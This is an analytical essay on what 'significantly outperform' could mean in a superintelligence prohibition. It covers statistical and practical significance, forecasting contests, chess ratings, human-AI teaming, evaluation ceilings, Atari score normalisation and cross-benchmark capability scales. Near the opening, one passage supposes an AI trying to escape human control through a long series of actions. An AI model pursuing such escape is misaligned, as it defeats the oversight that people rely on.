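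The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) combines this concern with a version of dominance. It lets a developer of general-purpose AI avoid an independent outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already on the market. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences.

Best performance is the wrong measure of danger when no one can both recognise the successful attempt and survive the failed ones. A terrorist with 1,000 designs for a virus, one of which works, would have to make and test them to find it, and a hacker's failed attempts may alert the target. Other dangers come from unreliability, which the EU code lists as a source of risk. An AI running a power grid could cause a disaster through one rare mistake. But an AI trying to escape human control through a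 long series of actions might need to succeed at nearly all of them, so high reliability would make it more dangerous.

A rule can therefore be cautious for deciding whether to deploy an AI but reckless for deciding whether to prohibit it. Requiring an AI to match doctors on every criterion before it replaces them protects patients, but a prohibition on superintelligence that used the same test would exempt a system that designed weapons better than any scientist but sometimes miscounted objects in a photograph. Since the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition until developers can proceed safely, its "outperform" makes more sense as a claim about what a system can achieve at its best than about whether it should be used in place of people.

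## How large a margin "significantly outperform" requires

"Significantly" can mean at least three things. An AI's lead over humans can be statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it; practically significant, meaning that it is large enough to affect what someone should do; or overwhelming, meaning that people have almost no hope of matching the AI. The best chess engines' lead is significant in all three senses, but on many tasks an AI's lead is significant in only some of them.

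### Leads that are real and leads that matter

Suppose an AI gets a proportion *a* of *n* cases right, and people get a proportion *h* of another *n* cases right. The usual test divides the lead by its standard error:

*z* = (*a* − *h*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

By convention, researchers call the lead statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. Here are two imaginary tests:

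| | Large test | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on each side | 100,000 | 50 |
| AI's accuracy | 90.5% | 90% |
| People's accuracy | 90.0% | 78% |
| AI's lead | 0.5 points | 12 points |
| *z* | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the lead | 0.2 to 0.8 points | −2 to 26 points |

The lead in the small test is 24 times as large, but only the lead in the large test is statistically significant. With the same percentages, the 12-point lead would be significant with about 70 cases per side, and the half-point lead would not be significant with fewer than about 27,000 per side. If "significantly" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* has this meaning, almost any lead would qualify in a large enough test, and a developer that didn't want its system to count as outperforming humans could run a small one. Statistical significance is evidence that a lead exists, but it is a poor definition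 of a large lead.

Researchers describe the size of a lead with an effect size, which does not grow with the number of cases. The simplest is the difference itself, such as 12 points. When scores have no familiar unit, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation *s*, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (AI's average − people's average) / *s*

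The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If both sides' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, even an AI with a *d* of 0.8 will outscore a randomly chosen person only about 71% of the time. It would need a *d* of about 3.3 to do so 99% of the time.

Cohen's labels also take no account of the stakes. A small improvement in preventing heart attacks can matter more than a large improvement in typing speed. Medical researchers deal with this by fixing a minimum important difference before a trial begins. For a new painkiller, they might ask patients and conclude that relief of less than 10 points on a 100-point scale would not be worth a daily pill. That choice also determines the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ*, each group needs about

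*n* ≈ 16*s*²/*δ*²

patients. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a minimum important difference of 10, each group needs about 100. A minimum of 5 points would require about 400.

The researchers then compare the confidence interval with both zero and the minimum. Suppose a hospital had decided in advance that only a lead of at least 5 points would justify switching to the AI. The large test would show that the AI's lead is real but too small, because the whole interval lies between 0 and 5. After the small test, the AI could still be slightly worse than people or far better. An interval of 6 to 14 points, for example, would show a lead large enough to justify switching.

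Setting the minimum margin in advance prevents people from choosing one to suit a result they have already seen. But the right minimum depends on the use. An extra half a percentage point of accuracy means 5,000 more correct readings a year for a screening programme that reads a million scans, but only one more for a clinic that reads 200. Anyone who read "significantly" in this practical sense would therefore need to set a separate minimum for each task and justify it.

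### A near-tie between bots and professional forecasters

Forecasting has a real example of a lead too small to interpret with confidence. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters chosen for their record. In the spring of 2026, both sides forecast the answers to 99 questions, such as the average price of petrol in the United States that April. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' answers.

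Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten that had done best on a separate set of questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of *b* and the professionals gave it *p*, the bots' score was

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest season alongside the earlier ones:

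| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. The summer result has a *p*-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The rough interval in the last row is calculated from that *p*-value.

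Two teams may still differ in skill even if the gap between their results could easily be due to chance. At the usual level of confidence, the spring interval rules out the bot team being more than about five points behind. That is enough to call the season a practical tie if the smallest difference that matters is five points, but not if it is one point. The summer interval is wider, so it supports a weaker conclusion, even though the measured gap is smaller.

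A tie does not count as "significantly outperform" on any reading, and the bots look even weaker against the best individuals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, down from nine in the spring, although luck can easily change such rankings.

Other tests have produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The blogger Alexander (2026) wrote in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. These results are good evidence that AI has caught up, but not yet that it has a lead large enough to matter.

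### Chess ratings and overwhelming leads

Chess players have a convenient way to express much larger leads. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

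Suppose an engine rated 3700 plays a person rated 2837, which is close to the rating that Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, has had in recent years. The gap is 863 points, so the engine's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−863/400)) ≈ 1/1.007 ≈ 99.3%

If the person never won, they would draw about one game in 72 and lose the rest. That is an overwhelming lead by any ordinary standard. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)* (Banks) listed 22 engines with ratings above 3700 in the chess variant Chess324 in July 2026, led by Stockfish 18 at 3827.

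Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't apply to those two ratings together, because ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players who earned them. These engines earned theirs against other engines, while Carlsen earned his against people. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged, but it would change the predicted score against Carlsen.

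Ratings also vary from list to list. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 reached more than 4000 on some lists, which is higher than the much newer version 18's rating on the Chess324 list. In the forum discussion *elo ratings in stockfish*, Kaufman adds that engine ratings overstate differences in human terms. The 99.3% figure is therefore an illustration rather than a measurement, though nobody doubts who would win.

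Playing the match would not produce a precise figure either. If the person never wins, a lead of 863 points implies one or two draws in 100 games, and a lead of 1,200 points implies about one draw in 500. A 100-game match would often end 100–0 in both cases, so it could show that the engine's lead was overwhelming but not which of the two leads it had.

### From "par-human" to "optimal"

*Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* appeared on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment. It divides performance into finer levels than Yudkowsky's scale does and gives dates for several of them in chess. The table omits the article's lowest level, at which the operators can do everything the AI can.

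| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker than people, but sometimes surprising | Chess programs against a master in 1986 |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | A home computer against a strong amateur at chess in 1991 |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess programs in about 2016 |
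| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, in ways they may not understand | First signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect | Draughts programs in 2007 |

The standard "always wins" is too strict even for the example used to illustrate it. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006 with two wins and four draws. Its score of 67% corresponds to a rating lead of about 120 points, although six games are too few for a good estimate. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) dates definitively superhuman chess to about the same time, 2005.

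The date when AI outperformed humans at chess therefore depends heavily on the level chosen. It is 1997 if winning a single match against the champion is enough, about 2005 if AI must be clearly superior, and about 2016 if it must be independent of human advice. A prohibition that used the last of these levels would not have applied to chess programs until nearly two decades after Deep Blue's victory.

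An AI doesn't have to reach the levels in order. For example, an optimal program for noughts and crosses is only par-human. Under Arbital's definitions, a system can also be strongly superhuman overall but sometimes play moves that human masters can see are wrong. KataGo is such a system, since a person who knew about the ring attack could spot the danger in time to avoid it.

### Whether human help still adds anything

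"Efficient" differs from the other levels because it concerns what people can still contribute. To test it, researchers have to compare an AI working alone with the same AI working with a person. In a review of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that showing that AI improves the person's work isn't enough. A beginner who copies an engine's moves will play far better than before without adding anything to the engine's play.

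By this test, chess engines were not yet efficient when they first became superhuman. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes tournaments from 2005 to 2008 in which teams of people and engines outperformed both the best people and the best engines playing alone. The human players reported that they did some things better than their programs. Arbital gives a tentative date for the end of this advantage and includes a request for a source.

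Shoresh also simulated such teams by combining Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. In the simulations, the combination had high potential to outperform either program alone. But achieving this depends on choosing well between the two programs' suggested moves, and the simulations don't establish that a person could do so with one of today's engines.

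Outside chess, the broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human–AI team against people alone | +0.64 |
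| Human–AI team against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, adding a person to an AI that was already better than people alone made the results worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The people must have overruled more of the AI's correct answers than wrong ones. In another experiment, on identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

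The hotel experiment suggests that people might have nothing useful to add even to an AI that is far from perfect. The AI was wrong about more than a quarter of the reviews, and its lead over people was large but not overwhelming. An AI can therefore appear efficient because its human partners are bad at deciding when to intervene, rather than because it far outperforms them.

Better training might change the result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When people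 saw both, the estimate was +0.30, though it is imprecise. No study in the group gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference may have other causes.

Medical evidence is also mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a review, concludes that clinicians with AI often do better than either alone. But in Wu and colleagues' test of medical advice, physicians with AI did worse than the leading models alone. Both findings can be right about the people and systems they cover, because a team's success depends on who advises the AI and how.

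It is hard to prove that a system is "efficient", meaning that no adviser could improve its performance, because that would require testing every kind of expert with every way of working together. A single helpful adviser would disprove it. Efficiency is also a poor measure of how large a system's lead is. KataGo would fail the test because of one strange weakness, despite its very large advantage in ordinary play, and a mediocre system could pass if its advisers were worse.

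### When people can no longer see the difference

A prohibition that depended on an overwhelming lead would also need someone able to detect that lead. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that nobody could do this on many tasks. Most tests compare an AI's answers with people's answers or judgements, and such tests can't show differences in capability above a certain level, called the human ceiling.

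Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The method would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters were much better than the programs. By the late 1990s, some of the moves they marked down would have been better than their own, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Even by playing against a program, a grandmaster might not be able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly better, since the grandmaster would lose in both cases.

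Errors in a test's answer key can completely hide an AI's lead over humans. Suppose experts write the key for a set of yes-or-no questions and get 10% of the answers wrong. A perfect AI will disagree with the key on exactly those questions, so it will score 90%. Now suppose another expert also gets 10% of the questions wrong, half of them questions the key also gets wrong. This expert matches the key on the 85% of questions where both are right and the 5% where both are wrong, and so ties with the perfect AI at 90%.

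If the person shared more of the answer key's mistakes, the AI would appear worse. Manheim gives the example of an AI that detects a cancer no radiologist can see. Its answer counts as a false alarm, so its score falls because it is better than the people who wrote the key.

Contests avoid this problem because the rules decide who wins. Nobody has to understand a chess engine's moves to see that it has given checkmate, and engines that all beat every human can still play each other. Forecasting is similar, because events decide who was right. Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a forecaster's success rate means little alone, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Comparing forecasters on the same questions shows who is better, and including groups that people already understand, such as members of the public, makes the scores meaningful.

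Answers that are easy to check are another way around the ceiling. A mathematician can verify a proof they couldn't have found, and a computer can verify one that no mathematician has the patience to read. For this reason, Manheim expects people to notice when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. But the problems must also be hard enough. If the best people and an AI both get full marks in a contest, their scores don't show which would do better on harder problems.

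Researchers can also use later outcomes to correct a human answer key. If the patient with the invisible cancer has a visible tumour a year later, the AI was right. Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check, but Kelly and colleagues and Blum and colleagues both checked in their breast-screening studies.

Outcomes are less useful for measuring an AI's lead when people must approve its advice before anyone acts on it. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe would harm the patient. If they reject the advice, nobody learns whether the drug would have worked. A trial could test it, but an ethics committee would probably refuse if every expert thought the drug dangerous, so the AI's advice would look like a mistake even if the AI were far better than the experts.

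Manheim's argument is weaker when the people marking a test know more than the people taking it, because the highest performance a test can measure depends on the quality of its answer key, however well the participants do. In Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, the judge had the published diagnosis, so the scoring could easily measure a lead as large as the AI's 47 points.

The problem is more serious for legal briefs, business plans and other work without an answer key. The experts who judge such work in GDPval might not recognise an argument that is better than any they could write, or they might prefer a familiar but weaker one. Until AI reaches the experts' own level, a rising win rate is good evidence that it is improving. Beyond that level, the win rate could stop rising, or even fall, while the work continued to improve.

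### Tasks with little room for a lead

On some tasks a large lead is impossible, however good the test. In draughts, for example, researchers at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that a game between two perfect players ends in a draw. Their program Chinook played the best human, Marion Tinsley, in 1994, and all six games were drawn before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. A perfect program would never lose to a player like Tinsley, but it might not win often either, so a program can reach Arbital's highest level with only a small margin.

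Chess engines may be approaching a similar limit. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder reports 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and other strong engines. Stockfish won 8,829, lost 1,398 and drew 16,773. It won more than six times as often as it lost, but because most games were drawn, its overall score was only 63.8%, equivalent to a lead of about 98 rating points.

Draws can limit even a perfect player's lead. If an engine can always draw with the white pieces, which move first, it will score at least 25% against any opponent over equal numbers of games with each colour. By the rating formula, no opponent could then be more than about 191 points ahead of it, since 400 × log₁₀(75/25) ≈ 191. To see differences between engines this strong, testers can start games from positions in which one side is already close to losing.

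A handicap can similarly measure a lead that is too large for ordinary games to show. In Go, the weaker player can start with several extra stones, and the number that makes the contest even measures the gap. Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo with a two-stone start is therefore more informative about the size of the lead than another defeat on equal terms would have been.

In forecasting, uncertainty about the world sets the limit. Suppose the available evidence justifies a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and the professionals say 60%. On many questions like this one, an ideal forecaster who said 70% would beat them by an average of

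0.7 × 100 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × 100 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 2.2 points

That is well within the uncertainty of about six points in Metaculus's summer result, so the best possible forecaster might finish in a statistical tie with professionals whose probabilities were off by ten percentage points on every question. The near-tie in 2026 is consistent with bots being no better than professionals, but a short contest could also miss a real lead, because good forecasters can be beaten only by a small margin.

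The conditions in which people use a system can also limit its lead. Manheim notes that driverless cars have to obey speed limits, so their crash figures can't be used to tell whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could manage. Crash rates also can't fall below zero, so a car that already avoids nearly all the crashes it could prevent has little left to gain on that measure, whatever else its software could do.

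When people already score near the maximum, changing the scoring rule can reveal a larger lead. If people are right 99% of the time and an AI is right 99.9% of the time, the AI leads by less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes. In arithmetic, a careful person and a computer may both get every sum right, so the computer has no lead in accuracy. Arbital still uses arithmetic as an example of strongly superhuman performance, because a computer can do the sums billions of times faster.

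## Comparing margins across tasks by reference to human scores

The best chess engines lead people by several hundred rating points. MAI-DxO led physicians who had access to references by 47 percentage points on difficult cases. In TasteVal, an average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8,841 less than an average attempt by an expert. These margins are all large, but we can't tell which is largest because rating points, percentage points and dollars have no common scale. For "significantly" to mean the same thing on every task, we need a way to convert between them.

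Even on a single test, the same gain in percentage points can mean very different reductions in errors. An AI that improves from 98% to 99% halves its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%.

The size of a lead also depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 hard questions right and a person gets 40. If the examiner adds 100 easy questions that both answer correctly, the scores become 90% and 70%. The AI's lead falls from 40 points to 20, though neither the AI nor the person has become better or worse.

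### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. Three of his types matter here:

| Scale | What the numbers show | A statement it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | "A did better than B" | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | "A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C" | Temperature in Celsius, chess ratings |
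| Ratio | All of that, and a true zero | "A took half as long as B" | Time, money, number of errors |

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true when someone converts them to an equally good scale. For example, calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C is not meaningful, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. Percentage comparisons of chess ratings fail for the same reason. A rating of 3700 is 30% higher than one of 2837, but adding 500 points to every rating, which changes no predictions, would reduce that to 26% while leaving the lead at 863 points.

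A test score is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, so 80 is twice 40, but it is usually only ordinal as a measure of ability, because the gap between two scores depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Comparing leads on different tasks requires at least an interval scale for each task and a reason to treat their units as equal. Most proposals base the unit on differences between people.

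### Percentiles of skilled adults

Percentiles are the simplest way to put every task on the same scale. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them in "Levels of AGI". An AI is "competent" at a task if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. It is "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their main table, which lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as virtuoso and Stockfish as superhuman.

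A percentile means the same thing in chess and radiology, which makes it useful for describing an AI that is still within the human range. But it shows only how the AI ranks against people. If people's scores follow a bell curve, an AI has to improve by about 0.25 standard deviations to get from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and by about 0.76 to get from the 99th to the 99.9th.

Once an AI outperforms every human, its percentile cannot rise. Chess engines rated 2900 and 3700 would both outperform 100% of humans, yet the stronger engine would score about 99% against the weaker one. Percentiles therefore can't show whether an AI that outperforms all humans does so significantly.

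A harder human comparison at the top extends the scale. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The AI would have to do better than this group in about a tenth of the time or less.

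The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would keep raising the bar. Genewein and colleagues point out that without this kind of restriction, people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The higher bar separates an AI that narrowly beats the best individual from one that beats a whole research field. But nobody could run this comparison, and an AI that met the bar would again have no measurable margin.

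### Atari games and the choice of human

Researchers who train AI to play video games have tried to measure how far an AI exceeds human level. Since 2013, many have used a collection of games, usually 57, for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. An AI learns each game by trial and error, with the game's score as its reward.

The raw scores are on very different scales. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, notes that scores run from −21 to 21 in Pong and from 0 to 999,900 in Chopper Command, so an average of raw scores would hardly register Pong at all. Researchers therefore convert each score into a human-normalised score:

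(AI's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. An AI that plays no better than this gets 0%, and one that matches the human gets 100%. The human scores came from professional game testers, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the human baseline as a person who has played for two hours.

The table uses figures from Fan for GDI-H³, an AI system from 2021:

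| Game | Random play | Human tester | GDI-H³ | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 15,100 | 22% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 24 | 1,936% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,994% |
| James Bond | 29 | 302.8 | 620,780 | 226,717% |

The formula gives every game the same zero and the same 100%, but it doesn't make the units equal. In Pong, 21 is the highest possible score, so no AI can get more than 118%. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the tester scored only 2.2 points more than random play, and dividing by such a small number makes any good result a huge percentage. The percentages therefore don't show that GDI-H³ was 16 times as superhuman at Double Dunk as at Pong.

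Taking the mean across games can magnify the problem. The mean for GDI-H³ over all 57 games was 9,621%, and James Bond alone contributed about 41% of the total. Without that game, the mean would have been about 5,700%. The median, which a few extreme games barely affect, was 1,146%.

The testers were also much weaker than the best players. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found world records for 58 of the 61 games they studied. On the scale set by the testers' scores, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, one of the best AI systems of the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

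Toromanoff and colleagues then replaced the tester's score with the world record. Both versions of the formula set random play at 0%, so an AI's new score is its old score divided by the record's old score. If an AI has 200% in a game where the record is 4,400%, its new score is about 4.5%. Rainbow's median fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. Its play had not changed, but it now appeared barely better than random instead of twice as good as people.

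The new baseline was harsh in some ways. A world record is one person's best game, while Rainbow's score was an average over many games. Many records also took hours of play, but researchers usually stopped the AI after 30 minutes. In games where an AI never dies, its score grows with time, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the usual time limit in their own tests, but Rainbow's median was still only 2.8%. Their improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1% and beat four records.

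DeepMind's Agent57 was the first system to beat the testers at all 57 games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, described this as outperforming "the standard human benchmark" and acknowledged that the benchmark might understate what people can do. In 2021, Fan found that at least 35 of the 57 world records still stood. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, reported a system with a mean of 10,077% on the testers' scale, about 100 times human level. It beat the world record in 24 of the 57 games.

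Changing the human baseline can change which of two AI systems looks better. According to Fan, MuZero, another DeepMind system, had a much higher median than GDI-H³ when scores were scaled to the testers' results, but a lower one when they were scaled to human records. The ranking can change because a new baseline affects the scaled scores more in some games than in others, and the two systems were good at different games.

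The testers' scores remain in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still treats results above 100% as suggesting superhuman ability, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the testers as a fixed reference. A fixed reference makes it easy to track progress between AI systems on the same game, but it is poor evidence of how far AI has surpassed people. It also has no obvious equivalent for tasks such as writing a legal brief, where a random attempt would be gibberish.

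### Multiples of the gap between good and great

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, takes its unit from the differences among people who do the work. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is about twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. On one task, the multiple is

(AI − best human) / (best human − median professional)

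and it has to be about 2 or more.

The definition is intuitively appealing. People in most fields know roughly how much better the best practitioner is than an ordinary one, and most would agree that an AI that beat the best practitioner by twice that margin was significantly better than anyone alive. The definition also needs only an interval scale, since adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the ratio between the two margins.

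In chess, the multiple depends heavily on who counts as a professional. An engine rated 3700 leads the best human, rated 2837, by 863 points. If the median professional is an ordinary tournament player rated 1500, the best human leads the median by 1,337 points and the multiple is about 0.65, well short of superintelligence. If only people who could make a living from the game count, the median might be about 2500. The best human's lead is then 337 points and the multiple is about 2.6, which makes the engine superintelligent at chess.

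Rearranging the formula gives the score an AI needs:

best human + 2 × (best human − median professional) = 3 × best human − 2 × median professional

If the median human rating is 2500, an engine needs a rating of 3511, which the best engines exceed. If the median is 1500, it needs 5511. Against an engine with that rating, the best human would expect about one draw in 2.4 million games. Such a rating may be impossible, since draws limit how far above today's engines even a perfect player can be rated. The formula also magnifies errors in the human scores. If a tester underestimates the best human by 50 points, the required score will be 150 points too low.

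The multiple is less useful for scores that may not be on an interval scale. Suppose the median radiologist is right about 90% of scans, the best is right about 98%, and an AI is right about 99.5%. The AI leads the best radiologist by 1.5 percentage points, and the best radiologist leads the median by 8, so the multiple is 0.19. A multiple of 2 would require an accuracy of 114%.

Someone could instead count how many times smaller the error rate becomes. The best radiologist makes a fifth as many errors as the median one, and the AI makes a quarter as many as the best. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of errors is an equal step, the multiple is now about 0.86. To reach 2, the AI would have to reduce the best radiologist's errors fivefold twice over, to 0.08%, which is demanding but possible. Both calculations use the same results, and the definition doesn't determine which is right.

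Tasks on which people get nearly the same scores cause the same problem as Double Dunk. If the best proofreader catches 99.2% of spelling mistakes and the median one catches 99.1%, an AI that catches 99.4% has a multiple of 2. If the best and the median are equal, the multiple is undefined.

### Placing many tests on one scale

In theory, a scale of ability doesn't need human scores. The Legg–Hutter score, which inspired Genewein and colleagues, is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could present, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly. It also assumes a common unit, because rewards on all tasks must already lie between the same limits.

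Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a scale from real results. They assume that each AI model *m* has a single level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* (a standard test) has a level of difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *α* is a number for each benchmark that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve is the one that predicts results from chess ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

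Suppose *α* is 4. If a model starts at 50% and its capability increases in steps of 0.5 units, its score rises to 88%, then 98.2%, then 99.8%. On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large as one from 50% to 51%. The scale therefore allows comparisons between gains at different score levels, which raw percentages alone do not, but the accuracy of those comparisons depends on the assumed curve.

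Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models did not need a score on every benchmark. If one group of models was scored on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, the results on B link the two groups. Researchers can therefore compare models that have no benchmark in common, including old models that would get nothing right on today's benchmarks and new ones that would get full marks on the old benchmarks.

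The result is an interval scale, because its zero and its unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its *α* to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These scores show that o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two, but not that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability of 3 would mean, and suggest describing improvements in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps".

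A single number predicts a model's results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions suggest that models also have different specialities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite another analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, which distinguishes models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

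The choice of tests also affects the scale. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice in the fit, even though the models had not changed. Ho and colleagues think their data lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Adding people to the scale

The Rosetta Stone scale ranks AI models against each other, so it doesn't show how far any of them is ahead of people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to fill this gap by treating groups of people as if they were extra AI models. It took their scores from published studies and fitted the formula again:

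| Group or AI model | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Average human | 0.55 |

GPT-5, the strongest AI model in the database, scored 2.81 on the refitted scale instead of 2.65, which put it above the individual experts and below the committee.

With people on the scale, the AI Futures Project's definition can be expressed as a single number. If the domain expert stands for the median professional and the top performer for the best human, an AI needs a capability of 3 × 4.53 − 2 × 2.54, or about 8.5. That number is far too sensitive to error to use, because an error of one unit in the top performer's position would move it by three units, and the position depends on just two results. A leading player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs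 were taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a set of competition problems. Leading AI models had passed 90% on those problems by 2025, so the top performer's large lead over GPT-5 probably comes almost entirely from GeoBench.

The other groups have similar weaknesses, since most have only two to four results each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, one group of experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%. Skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The questions were too hard for them, but a score that low can't show by how much, and the formula doesn't adjust for guessing.

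A reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post objected that AI had clearly not surpassed average people and experts, because employers still hire them. The group replied that its results apply only to well-defined technical questions with a time limit, and that matching experts on those does not mean an AI can replace them at work. The margins on the scale therefore measure, at best, how AI compares with humans on this kind of test.

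### Whether one scale fits both people and machines

The formula assumes that the same tests are hard for everyone. If test A is harder than test B, then anyone who does well on A should do even better on B, at least when scores rise equally sharply with ability on both. This is roughly true among people. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where objects are in a room, but AI models often solve the chemistry problem and fail the simple question.

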